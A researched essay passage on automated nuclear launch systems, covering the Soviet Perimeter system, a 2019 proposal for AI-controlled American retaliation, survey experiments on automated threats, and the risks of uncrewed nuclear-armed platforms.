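Someone first had to switch the system on. According to Blair, in a crisis the general staff (the top Soviet military body) would send a "fail deadly" message from its war room to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The general staff normally kept the codes that unlock the missiles to itself, so that lower ranks could not launch without permission. The message contained part of those codes, and from then on the bunker could produce a valid launch order without Moscow.

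The system then used measurements of radiation, ground tremors and air pressure to check whether a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). If one had, the system checked whether it could still reach the leadership. While the link worked, the leaders could decide for themselves whether to launch. If the link had failed, the system treated the leaders as dead, and launch authority passed to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

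Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes a similar description from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. In Hoffman's account, the duty officers were deep underground in hardened concrete globes. They could act if they had advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no contact with their superiors.

The officers would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters, rather than the nuclear missiles themselves. A buried antenna would send the order to the rockets' launch sites, as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would then fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the signal to fire. An attack might have cut the cables and destroyed the radio masts on the ground, but would have had trouble reaching a transmitter in space.

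Soviet forces rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. A command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing remarkable about them.

Perimeter was much safer than a machine that fires on a radar or satellite warning, because its trigger was an explosion. None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 or 1995 would have met its conditions, because no bomb went off. The risk was that another event, such as a nuclear accident near Moscow during a crisis, might meet them by shaking the ground, releasing radiation and cutting the lines to the general staff. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, list three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war: a false indication of attack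 from Perimeter, a false alarm from early warning, and a conventional war near Russia that escalates.

### How automatic was it?

Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker were there to do. Blair writes that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". Hoffman describes officers who *could* launch the command rockets, which suggests they had a choice.

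The human control commitment would allow Perimeter if the officers were free to refuse to launch, and forbid it if they were there only to turn keys. In the first case, Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation, with sensors to signal when the officers' authority had begun. In the second, the last real decision came when the general staff switched the system on, perhaps hours before anyone knew whether an attack was coming. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the officers may have had no discretion under their orders but still been physically able to refuse.

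Accounts also disagree about the role of the crews at the missiles. In Blair's account, the command rockets would fire the missiles directly, including those on trucks, and could bypass local commanders. Horowitz writes that in most accounts the rockets would notify commanders in the field of an order to launch. The launch would then depend on many more people, who might hesitate.

Specialists also dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system, as Horowitz notes. KPBS (2009) told radio listeners that the Soviet Union had built it in 1984, the year of the test. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, put its deployment in the late 1980s. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Thompson he hoped to God "the Soviets were more sensible than that."

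Perimeter's present condition is even less clear. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it and kept it on constant combat alert. ABC News reported in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's land-based missile forces in the 1990s, described it as improved and functioning, but Warrior Maven points out that he did not make clear what he meant by either word. Schwartz and Horowitz said in January 2026 only that it "may still be active in some form". Russia probably still has something called Perimeter, but outsiders cannot say whether an officer in the bunker could refuse to launch.

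### Retaliation without leaders

The usual argument for an automatic launch system is that it deters enemies from trying to prevent retaliation by killing a country's leaders. For example, an enemy would have less reason to attack if it knew that Soviet missiles would launch even if the leaders in Moscow were dead.

But such a system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows it exists. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but doesn't tell anyone in time. Strangelove's complaint about this supplied the title for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009). The real Soviet Union also kept its system secret. Thompson, in a passage in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), gives three reasons: Soviet officials were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find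 a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly "to deter themselves".

The third reason is a better argument than it sounds. Suppose the warning system reports incoming missiles and the Soviet leader has a few minutes to respond. If he waits and the report is true, he may die before he can give an order. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait, knowing that it will retaliate without him if the report is true and do nothing if it is false, because no bombs will explode. He then has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. This works even if the system is secret, because the leader is the one who needs reassuring.

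The United States had a similar problem. In autumn 1979 William Odom, a White House aide, argued against launching Minuteman missiles on electronic warning. He thought the sensors were "just not good enough" to show that an attack was under way, and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" (National Security Archive, 2019). A government that can wait before launching avoids both problems.

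However, Perimeter could only make up for dead leaders. If a first strike also destroyed the missiles in their silos, the command rockets could not launch them, so a Soviet leader who feared for his silos still had a reason to fire early. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Soviet command system relied on launch on warning, and Russia kept that posture and regularly practised it. If that is right, Perimeter can have relieved only part of the pressure to fire early. If Soviet planners mainly expected to absorb an attack first, as the study of Petrov's alarm holds, Perimeter mattered more, because they needed a way to give the order afterwards.

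The United States addressed the same fear mostly through pre-delegation, which let commanders order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's sensors checked for nearly the same conditions. Blair calls pre-delegation the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". It has its own dangers, but it shows that a state can prepare for decapitation without an automatic trigger.

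### An American dead hand?

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening the time a president would have to respond. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. A RAND engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes to respond. Radar might detect stealthy cruise missiles very late or not at all.

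Lowther and McGiffin considered three other ways to deal with the shortage of time. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by puting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. They saw serious drawbacks in each. The first would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans before any response, and they called the second "antithetical to American values".

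In their fourth option, the president would choose responses to various attacks in advance. Artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that AI has many failures and that no system could practise nuclear war the way a program practises the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose.

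They also said that the system would go well beyond Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, but the American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, so a false alarm could set it off. The best argument for Perimeter is that it gives a president time to wait. That argument doesn't apply to the American system, because the president would have already handed over the decision when waiting is most useful.

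Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, soon reported the proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a plan to give AI control of the launch button, with "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. The fullest reply came from Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst and army reservist. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denied that the new weapons had changed the balance much. He argued that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, takes longer to cross a great distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it leaves more time to respond. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles do threaten Washington, but that threat was already decades old. Even if a surprise attack succeeded against every target on land, some American submarines would be at sea and able to retaliate.

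O'Brien also thought that an automated system would fail in the very conditions it was meant for. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and, once fighting began, attack the satellites and communications that supplied the system with information. Go was a poor comparison because both players can see the whole board. O'Brien asked how a system tolerant enough to ignore confusing or missing data would solve the problem any better than people do.

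He also doubted that the AI of 2019 could cope with ambiguous information. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that part of his reply is weaker now. His argument about enemy action is unaffected, because better reasoning cannot recover data from a destroyed satellite.

The more practical objection is that other measures address decapitation and still leave the decision with people. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", as the United Kingdom's do, with written instructions from the head of government for use if the government no longer exists. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that Lowther and McGiffin have nonetheless returned to their argument in a second article.

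### Throwing away the steering wheel

An automatic system might also appeal to a state that isn't worried about a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and bargaining, explained in the 1960s why giving up choices can be an advantage.

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Schelling compared the problem to two mountaineers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other does as he says, the other can reasonably ignore him. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. He can then create enough danger that his companion would rather give in, without ever having to choose death. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

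Even a small risk of nuclear war can make a country back down. Suppose a country would lose *G* by backing down and *L* in a nuclear war, and that refusing to back down brings a chance *p* of nuclear war. If the country simply compares expected losses, it will back down when *pL* is greater than *G*, that is, when *p* is greater than *G*/*L*. If nuclear war would be a thousand times worse than losing the dispute, a risk of just over one in a thousand is enough.

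Schelling's other example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still steer. Leaders can commit themselves less completely, for example by making threats in public, where backing down would be embarrassing, or by placing forces on high alert. With all of these, somebody still has to decide to launch, and that person may lose his nerve. An automatic system removes that decision, and "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as the political scientist Dan Reiter puts it in a passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote.

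The RAND strategist Herman Kahn had already taken this reasoning to its limit in 1960 with an imaginary Doomsday Machine, a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the earth (*Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine*, Air Force Magazine, 2014). It would go off by itself if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Kahn used the machine to dramatise the view, common at the time, that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. He thought that view was mad, and he was not recommending the machine.

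The steering-wheel tactic works only if the opponent sees the driver throw the wheel out of the car and the driver can't get it back. Perimeter didn't meet the first condition, because Moscow kept it secret. A system with an off switch doesn't meet the second, because the enemy can hold firm and wait for someone to switch it off. A government could test its system in public, but that would show only that the system works, not that anybody has left it on. The tactic also fails if both drivers use it, because neither can then steer away from a crash.

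### What British MPs and the public thought

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested Schelling's argument in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Their scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

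Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision himself. Others read that he had announced a fully automated response. Under that system, Russian AI would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

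The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, to measure whether the threat was credible. They also asked whether the UK should join in the missile and air attacks anyway, to measure whether the threat worked. The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and used milder wording, without the sentences on who would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

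**Automated threats compared with threats that Putin would carry out himself**

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower (20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9%) | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
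| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The public found automated threats more believable in both studies, but this clearly made people less willing to fight only in the first. The MPs found the automated threat no more believable but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can reason with it in a crisis, and so acted more cautiously. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down.

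Either explanation could be right, but the result may also be partly luck. In the earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the MPs' answers moved by only 0.18 of a point on the full seven-point scale. The automated version of the scenario also contains an extra public announcement by Putin, and that, rather than the computer, may have made it seem more serious. And the scenario removes the doubt that would matter most in real life, whether the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in an August 2026 summary that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, which makes the results sound clearer than they were.

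The threats could also backfire, but automation seems to have had little to do with it. The earlier version of the study includes a baseline in which Putin warns NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or under Putin's own control, made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for much higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation had no significant further effect on any of these opinions. The researchers think there was little room for one because any nuclear threat already alarmed people. They did not ask the MPs these questions.

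This finding suggests that a hostile reaction may not discourage automation. A leader who has already decided to make a nuclear threat might face little extra foreign public opposition for handing it to a machine. The accident results are more worrying, because a leader who wants to frighten an opponent may welcome the public's belief that an automated system is more likely to launch by mistake. However, support for crossing Putin's line in the first study remained between 42% and 47%, so automation was far from decisive.

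### When false triggers cancel the benefit

An automatic launch system may deter attacks, but it can also start a war by mistake. The following example uses invented numbers to show how to compare that benefit with that risk.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a country is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that an automatic launch system would cut it to 1 in 2,000. The system would then lower the yearly chance of attack by 1 in 2,000 (1/1,000 − 1/2,000). If a false trigger would do as much harm as an attack, the country is worse off with the system if it misfires more than once in 2,000 years on average.

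By the rule of three discussed earlier, no state could demonstrate a rate that low in advance. The break-even point also depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| What the system does | Break-even rate of false triggers |
|---|---|
| Cuts the yearly chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Cuts it only to 1 in 1,100, because submarines already deter most attacks | 1 in 11,000 years |
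| Cuts it to 1 in 2,000, and also cuts the yearly chance that leaders fire on a false warning from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 1,300 years |
| Cuts it to 1 in 2,000, but is on for only one day a year | 1 in 2,000 days of operation |

The second row is roughly the American position as O'Brien sees it. A country that can already retaliate gains little from automation, so it should tolerate almost no risk of a misfire. The third row takes into account the Soviet idea of self-deterrence, which makes the system only slightly easier to justify.

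The last row is a strong argument for keeping the system off until a crisis. A system that runs one day a year needs to go only 2,000 days of operation, or about five and a half years, between misfires. But those days would fall in crises, when explosions, jamming and broken communications are most likely. An enemy could also attack while the system was off. A state that wants protection against a surprise attack in calm times has to leave the system running, so it has to meet the requirement in the first row.

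No government could put reliable figures into this calculation, because it could not measure how much an automatic system had reduced the chance of attack. The arithmetic does show that such a system is justified only if the deterrence it adds outweighs the risk it adds. The stronger a country's other forces are, the harder this is to achieve.

### Do secure states take fewer risks?

Horowitz similarly predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. Insecure states may accept unreliable software in exchange for speed. He names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that might be more tempted than others. He calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

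There is some evidence that states are more willing to automate launch when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. In war games run by Schneider and her colleagues, fear of hacking made teams readier to automate. The United States, which can retaliate from submarines, said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use.

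Perimeter fits Horowitz's claim less neatly. The Soviet Union of 1984 had thousands of warheads, including some on submarines and mobile launchers, so few states have had better reason to expect that some of their weapons would survive. Its leaders worried that no one would be alive to order a launch. The claim therefore fits this case better if "second-strike capability" includes the survival of command as well as of weapons. Under that definition, a state could double its arsenal and still be tempted to automate if its leaders all worked in one city.

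China is also an awkward case for the theory. Its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an estimate of roughly 600 warheads, with about 1,500 projected for 2035. Yet China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should keep control. Perhaps China feels secure enough, or perhaps the agreement reveals little about its plans. Unless someone can measure how secure a state feels separately from how it behaves, the theory fits either outcome.

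Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its weakness in conventional forces, which is separate from its ability to retaliate. He also points out that authoritarian governments often distrust their own soldiers and may like machines that need fewer of them. The only state known to have built something close to an automatic launch system was authoritarian, secretive and afraid of decapitation, so it is impossible to tell from this one case which of these traits mattered.

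A further difficulty is that Schelling's argument gives secure states a motive too. In the Estonian scenario, Russia has a large arsenal and automates to keep what it has seized, not to survive a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish this offensive use from Perimeter's defensive purpose. Confidence in its second strike would do little to stop a state from automating for offensive reasons, and might even encourage it, since a leader who is sure that nobody can disarm him has less to fear from taking risks.

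Leaders are reluctant to adopt automatic launch because they dislike limiting their own choices, an objection Horowitz himself raises, citing Dan Reiter's *Untied Hands*. Armed forces also want full control of their most destructive weapons. The record mostly supports this objection. In some six decades of computerised nuclear command, there is no well-documented case of a state leaving a fully automatic trigger switched on. Even the Soviet general staff kept control of the switch and put officers in the bunker.

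The objection is most convincing for a leader who expects to live through the crisis. In the scenario, Putin would have to let a computer decide whether a NATO sortie over Estonia should lead to Moscow's destruction, and he would give up the chance to change his mind, strike a bargain or admit to a bluff. A leader who fears decapitation gives up much less, because Perimeter would take over only after he could no longer decide anything. He would keep all of those options while he was alive.

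## Why treat an uncrewed bomber or submarine differently from a missile?

An obvious objection to the uncrewed platform commitment is that missiles have no crew either. In 2011 General James Cartwright, who had earlier led US Strategic Command, told *Time* magazine that nobody had shown him anything that required a person in the Air Force's next bomber. He has also pointed out that states already trust ballistic missiles to deliver nuclear weapons with nobody aboard. If that argument is right, it is odd for the commitment to bar only those uncrewed vehicles that can return to base.

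### Before the decision and after it

Horowitz and colleagues reply that a platform, unlike a missile, can go on patrol. A ballistic missile leaves its silo only after somebody has decided to use it. A bomber may carry a live weapon for many hours before anyone decides whether to use it, and a submarine may do so for months. Nearly all such patrols should end with the weapon back at base.

During a patrol, the crew of a bomber or submarine looks after the weapon. If there is no crew, this job falls to the radio link with the operators and to the software that takes over when the link is down. Horowitz and colleagues write that leaders who sent an uncrewed vehicle on a nuclear patrol would in effect have delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to the link and the software. This goes too far if the weapon needs a code from home before it can explode, but the link and the software would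 certainly control where the weapon went.

Software steers a missile too, but only after a person has decided to launch it. A fault might send the warhead to the wrong city, but someone had already chosen nuclear war. A drone on patrol carries its weapons before anyone has made that choice, so a fault aboard it could cause a nuclear incident that nobody had decided on.

Silos complicate this because they have no crew inside. The two officers responsible for a group of ten Minuteman missiles work in a bunker miles away and control them through buried cables. Horowitz and colleagues therefore count the silo and its control centre together as the launch platform. This is slightly awkward, but the reasoning behind the commitment still holds. A missile in a silo stays in place, guards and technicians can drive to it, and a cable buried on home soil is much harder to jam than a radio signal. The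 reasoning depends on people being able to physically reach the weapon before anyone has decided to use it, which requires a crew if the weapon is on a moving vehicle.

The distinction is weakest for a one-way vehicle that can wait near its target for an order. Horowitz writes that Russia's Poseidon torpedo could in theory do this for years.

### When the link fails

Suppose a state loses contact with one of its weapons during a crisis, before anyone has ordered an attack. It doesn't know whether the cause is jamming, a broken antenna or the destruction of a headquarters.

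On a crewed bomber, the crew will try their other radios. American bombers have long flown under a rule that they turn back unless they receive a valid order to continue, so they do not attack if they hear nothing. The crew can fly back to their base, or to another airfield if their own has been destroyed. They can keep the weapon switched to safe, or cut the power to it if the controls malfunction. They can also notice things that planners did not anticipate, such as a news broadcast continuing as normal.

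If a remotely piloted bomber loses its radio link, what it does next depends on instructions that engineers wrote earlier, perhaps years earlier. The engineers have to specify how many seconds of silence count as a failure, since radio links often drop out briefly, and whether the aircraft then circles, goes home or carries on. Going home requires navigation that the enemy hasn't corrupted, enough fuel, a runway that still exists and a route that won't look like an attack. The engineers also need rules for an aircraft that reaches home and gets no answer, and for one that received only part of an order before the link failed.

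A silo-based missile stays in the ground until it receives a valid launch command, and nobody can recall it after launch. In October 2010, an equipment fault caused launch crews in Wyoming to lose normal contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour, and the missiles stayed in their silos. An airborne command post can launch such missiles by radio if the bunkers are out of action, but it must also send a valid command.

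**A lost link during a crisis, before any order to attack**

| | Crewed bomber | Remotely piloted bomber | Missile in its silo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold fire? | The crew | Only the software | Nobody needs to, because the missile waits for a valid command |
| Who can turn it back? | The crew | Only the software, if it can still navigate | It has not gone anywhere (after launch, nobody can) |
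| Who can disarm the weapon? | The crew can make it safe in flight | Only the software, until the aircraft lands | Technicians who drive to the site |
| What must the software know in advance? | Very little, since the crew has standing orders and can improvise | How long to wait, where to go, which orders still count and when to give up | To ignore everything except a valid launch command |

Any rule for what a remotely piloted bomber should do when it loses contact gives the enemy something to exploit. If the bomber returns to base, an enemy with a good jammer can stop it from attacking. If it attacks anyway, it has an automatic trigger, and its owner has also broken the commitment to human control.

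A crewed bomber that turns back when it hears nothing is open to the same jamming, so its crew's only advantage there is having more ways to find out what is happening. The difference between crewed and uncrewed craft is greater under water. Radio works badly through seawater, as Horowitz and colleagues note, so a submarine is often out of contact for ordinary reasons. A British captain who believes that his government no longer exists can open the prime minister's letter and follow it. An uncrewed submarine would need software to determine whether the government still existed, which is close to what Perimeter did.

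### Faults, hijackers and lost warheads

A lost link is only one way an uncrewed patrol could go wrong. In 2007, a software fault disabled the navigation, fuel systems and some of the communications of eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line, according to Horowitz and colleagues. The pilots returned to Hawaii by following their tanker aircraft. A drone with the same fault would have needed a rule for that situation, which nobody had foreseen. NASA removed nearly all the errors from the space shuttle's software, but that took teams of engineers for about 500,000 lines of code, and the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million.

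In the CNAS paper, Scharre and Horowitz argue that an uncrewed platform "by definition" raises the risk that an accident leaves a machine to decide on nuclear use. That seems right if everything else about the vehicle is the same. But having a crew doesn't make a nuclear patrol safe. American B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. There is no comparable record for uncrewed nuclear patrols, so nobody can say how the accident rates would compare.

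Unlike a fault, an intruder can choose when to act. The radio link is the obvious way in, but Horowitz and colleagues add that an intruder could get physical access to the vehicle or hide malicious code in the software that ground staff use to maintain it. Cutting the link and making the vehicle fully autonomous would close one route, but the owner could then no longer recall it. In the worst case they describe, a third party takes over one state's nuclear platform and uses it to attack another, starting a war between the two. They consider this less likely than the other dangers, and it would take an extraordinary hacker.

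Losing an uncrewed vehicle is much easier to imagine. In 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. Iran said it had brought the drone down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. If the drone had carried a nuclear weapon, its loss would have given Iran a warhead to study and caused a crisis over how to get it back.

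The disagreement about the RQ-170 also shows how hard it can be to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act. If a nuclear-armed drone lost its link and drifted towards a rival's border, its owner could telephone to say it was an accident, but would say the same if it were an attack. The rival's fighter pilots couldn't get an answer from the aircraft by radio or gesture, as they might from a lost crew. Scharre and Horowitz accept that people cause this kind of confusion too, since a government can't always tell whether a rival's officer is acting on orders.

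They take the same view of forces that nobody can recall. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not reached them. An uncrewed platform with a broken link could also keep fighting a war that its owners had agreed to stop. Unlike the platform, soldiers who had somehow heard the news could have stopped by themselves.

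### The American military and the B-21

American officers have mostly wanted people aboard, though they haven't always given the same reasons. *RPA Vector*, the U.S. Air Force's 2013–2038 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, was very ambitious about drones except for nuclear strike. Defense One's *Air Force* (2014) reported that the service thought drones could take over air combat, refuelling, airlift, medical evacuation and long-range precision attack. The planners doubted both the technology and the principle of using them for nuclear strike, writing that it "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed" and that the Air Force might not consider it even then.

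General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's bombers and land-based missiles, was more definite in September 2016. The Air Force had just named its new stealth bomber the B-21 Raider, and there was talk that it would be able to fly without a crew. *Air Force Wants to Keep Man in the Loop with B-21 Raider* (2016) quotes him as liking a man or woman in the loop "very much", particularly for "the dual-capable mission with the nuclear weapons". (A dual-capable aircraft can carry conventional or nuclear weapons.) On the same occasion, Randall Walden, who ran the office developing the bomber, treated uncrewed flight as part of the stated requirement and said the question was when to introduce it.

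Rand may have been thinking of nuclear safety, but Scharre and Horowitz caution that remarks like his could also reflect bureaucratic motives. An air force run largely by pilots has its own reasons to prefer crewed aircraft. Cartwright, who was sceptical about the crew, came from the Marines, not the air force.

The option of flying the B-21 without a crew is still open. General Stephen Davis, who took over Global Strike Command in November 2025, called uncrewed flight "a future capability for the aircraft" in The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*. He said the command was planning for crewed aircraft for now.

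On 9 July 2026 the Air Force decided to crew the B-21 with two pilots. Davis's predecessor, General Thomas Bussiere, had recommended one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist who handles weapons and sensors but doesn't fly the aircraft, according to *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force will retrain some weapon systems officers as pilots to keep their experience. Exchange Monitor's *B-21 to have two pilots instead of one in pilot transition program* points out that the Air Force chose two pilots despite a serious pilot shortage.

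This decision is easy to overinterpret. Both proposals put two people in the aircraft, so the Air Force wasn't deciding whether to have a crew. The official reason, given in the U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, is that two pilots best suit the aircraft's "mission profile", which has no obvious connection with control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that the United States had decided not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear bomber with the B-21. That matches present plans, but Davis's answer suggests that a later general could revisit the question without redesigning the aircraft from scratch.

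### What a state could gain by removing the crew

Crews get tired and need food, which limits how long a crewed platform can stay out. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 missions at about 40 hours. The B-21 will have a toilet, somewhere to prepare food and room for one crew member to rest, but Davis expects its missions to be limited in much the same way. Uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours by 2015. With refuelling in the air, they could stay up for several days, until the engine ran short of lubricant or something broke. The record for any refuelled aircraft is 64 days, set by a small Cessna that took off in 1958 with two men aboard.

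Horowitz argues that platforms able to stay out for months could give a state with only a few bombers or submarines a more reliable means of retaliation than platforms that must return often. Weapons at a known base are easy to destroy in a surprise attack, but those in the air or under the sea are much harder to find.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a navy has four missile submarines and can keep one at sea, which is roughly the British arrangement. An enemy can destroy every submarine in port and has a 20% chance of finding and sinking each one on patrol, so it has a 20% chance of destroying the whole force. If uncrewed submarines could stay out long enough to keep three of the four at sea at all times, the enemy would have to sink all three, and its chance of success would fall to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

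A reckless government might gamble on a one-in-five chance of success, but it would be unlikely to gamble on one in 125. The submarines' owner would also have less reason to launch in response to a doubtful warning. In this example, uncrewed submarines make nuclear war less likely, and a promise to keep people aboard would forbid them.

The calculation assumes that the enemy has to find each submarine separately, but three uncrewed submarines would run the same software, so a single flaw or stolen key might disable them all at once. The long patrols also depend on machinery that can run for months with nobody aboard to repair it. Bombers need frequent refuelling to stay in the air for long, and the Palomares bomber crashed after colliding with its tanker. The United States kept armed bombers in the air around the clock for much of the 1960s and stopped after the Thule crash.

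Long patrols also don't protect a state against decapitation. A state worried about this would be tempted to let the software fire without an order, which would break both promises.

The patrols might not reassure rivals either. Horowitz and colleagues list one advantage of armed drones as being able to wait closer to their targets than crewed bombers can, and so strike sooner. The targeted country would see that as preparation for a surprise attack. Horowitz and colleagues also expect that cheap drones, the kind a poorer state could afford, would be easier to shoot down than expensive ones.

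Horowitz thinks most states will keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms anyway, because they won't want a nuclear weapon on anything they might lose control of. He admits that Russia is a large exception. The United States would give up very little by making the commitment, since its crewed submarines already provide what longer uncrewed patrols would offer. A country with a handful of submarines and a powerful enemy would give up much more.

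### Could a lock replace the crew?

The Air Force planners of 2013 left room for safeguards, and the most promising is a lock on the weapon itself. Many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until it receives the right code. American launch orders already include an unlocking code, so a bomber crew can't decide on its own to use its weapons.

A state could build a stricter version for an uncrewed platform. The code would never be stored aboard. Two officers in different places would each have to send half of it, and the weapon would relock unless they kept renewing their permission. A hijacker who controlled every computer on the vehicle could then steer it anywhere but couldn't set off a nuclear explosion.

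Such a lock might well prevent unauthorised use better than a crew would. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain thought that war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, and other officers talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close he came to firing. A lock would have made the argument aboard unnecessary, although the story is often told in praise of human judgement.

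The lock would do less about the other dangers. It wouldn't help recover a lost drone or reassure a neighbouring country frightened by its presence. A government that captured a locked warhead might be unable to detonate it, but could still take it apart to study its design and recover its nuclear material. And once the officers had sent the code, nobody aboard could notice a problem with the order or the target.

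Remote authorisation also depends on the link that an enemy would attack first. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan on the "always-never dilemma". A nuclear force must always be ready to fire when its leaders order it to, and must never fire when they haven't. Sagan considers it effectively impossible to achieve both. A weapon that locks itself whenever the signal drops guards well against unauthorised firing but may fail to fire when ordered. Its designers could reduce that risk only by letting it stay unlocked for longer without a signal. Crewed forces face the same dilemma, but a crew can take account of what it learns during the patrol, while the designers of an uncrewed platform have to decide before it leaves how many minutes it can stay unlocked without a signal.

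## Which weapons come close to breaking the second promise?

No public evidence shows that any state has put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed bomber or submarine. But Russia and North Korea are developing uncrewed nuclear weapons that travel for many hours or even days, and one of them may be able to wait at sea for an order. Whether these weapons would break the second promise depends on its wording. A narrow wording, like the CNAS paper's, would bar only recoverable uncrewed vehicles armed with nuclear weapons. A broad wording would bar any uncrewed system that is meant to deliver a nuclear weapon and can travel or wait for a long time.

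Most of what the public knows about these weapons comes from governments that want to frighten other governments. Outsiders can check some of it from photographs of submarines, test ranges and support aircraft, but can't see how a weapon receives its orders.

### Poseidon

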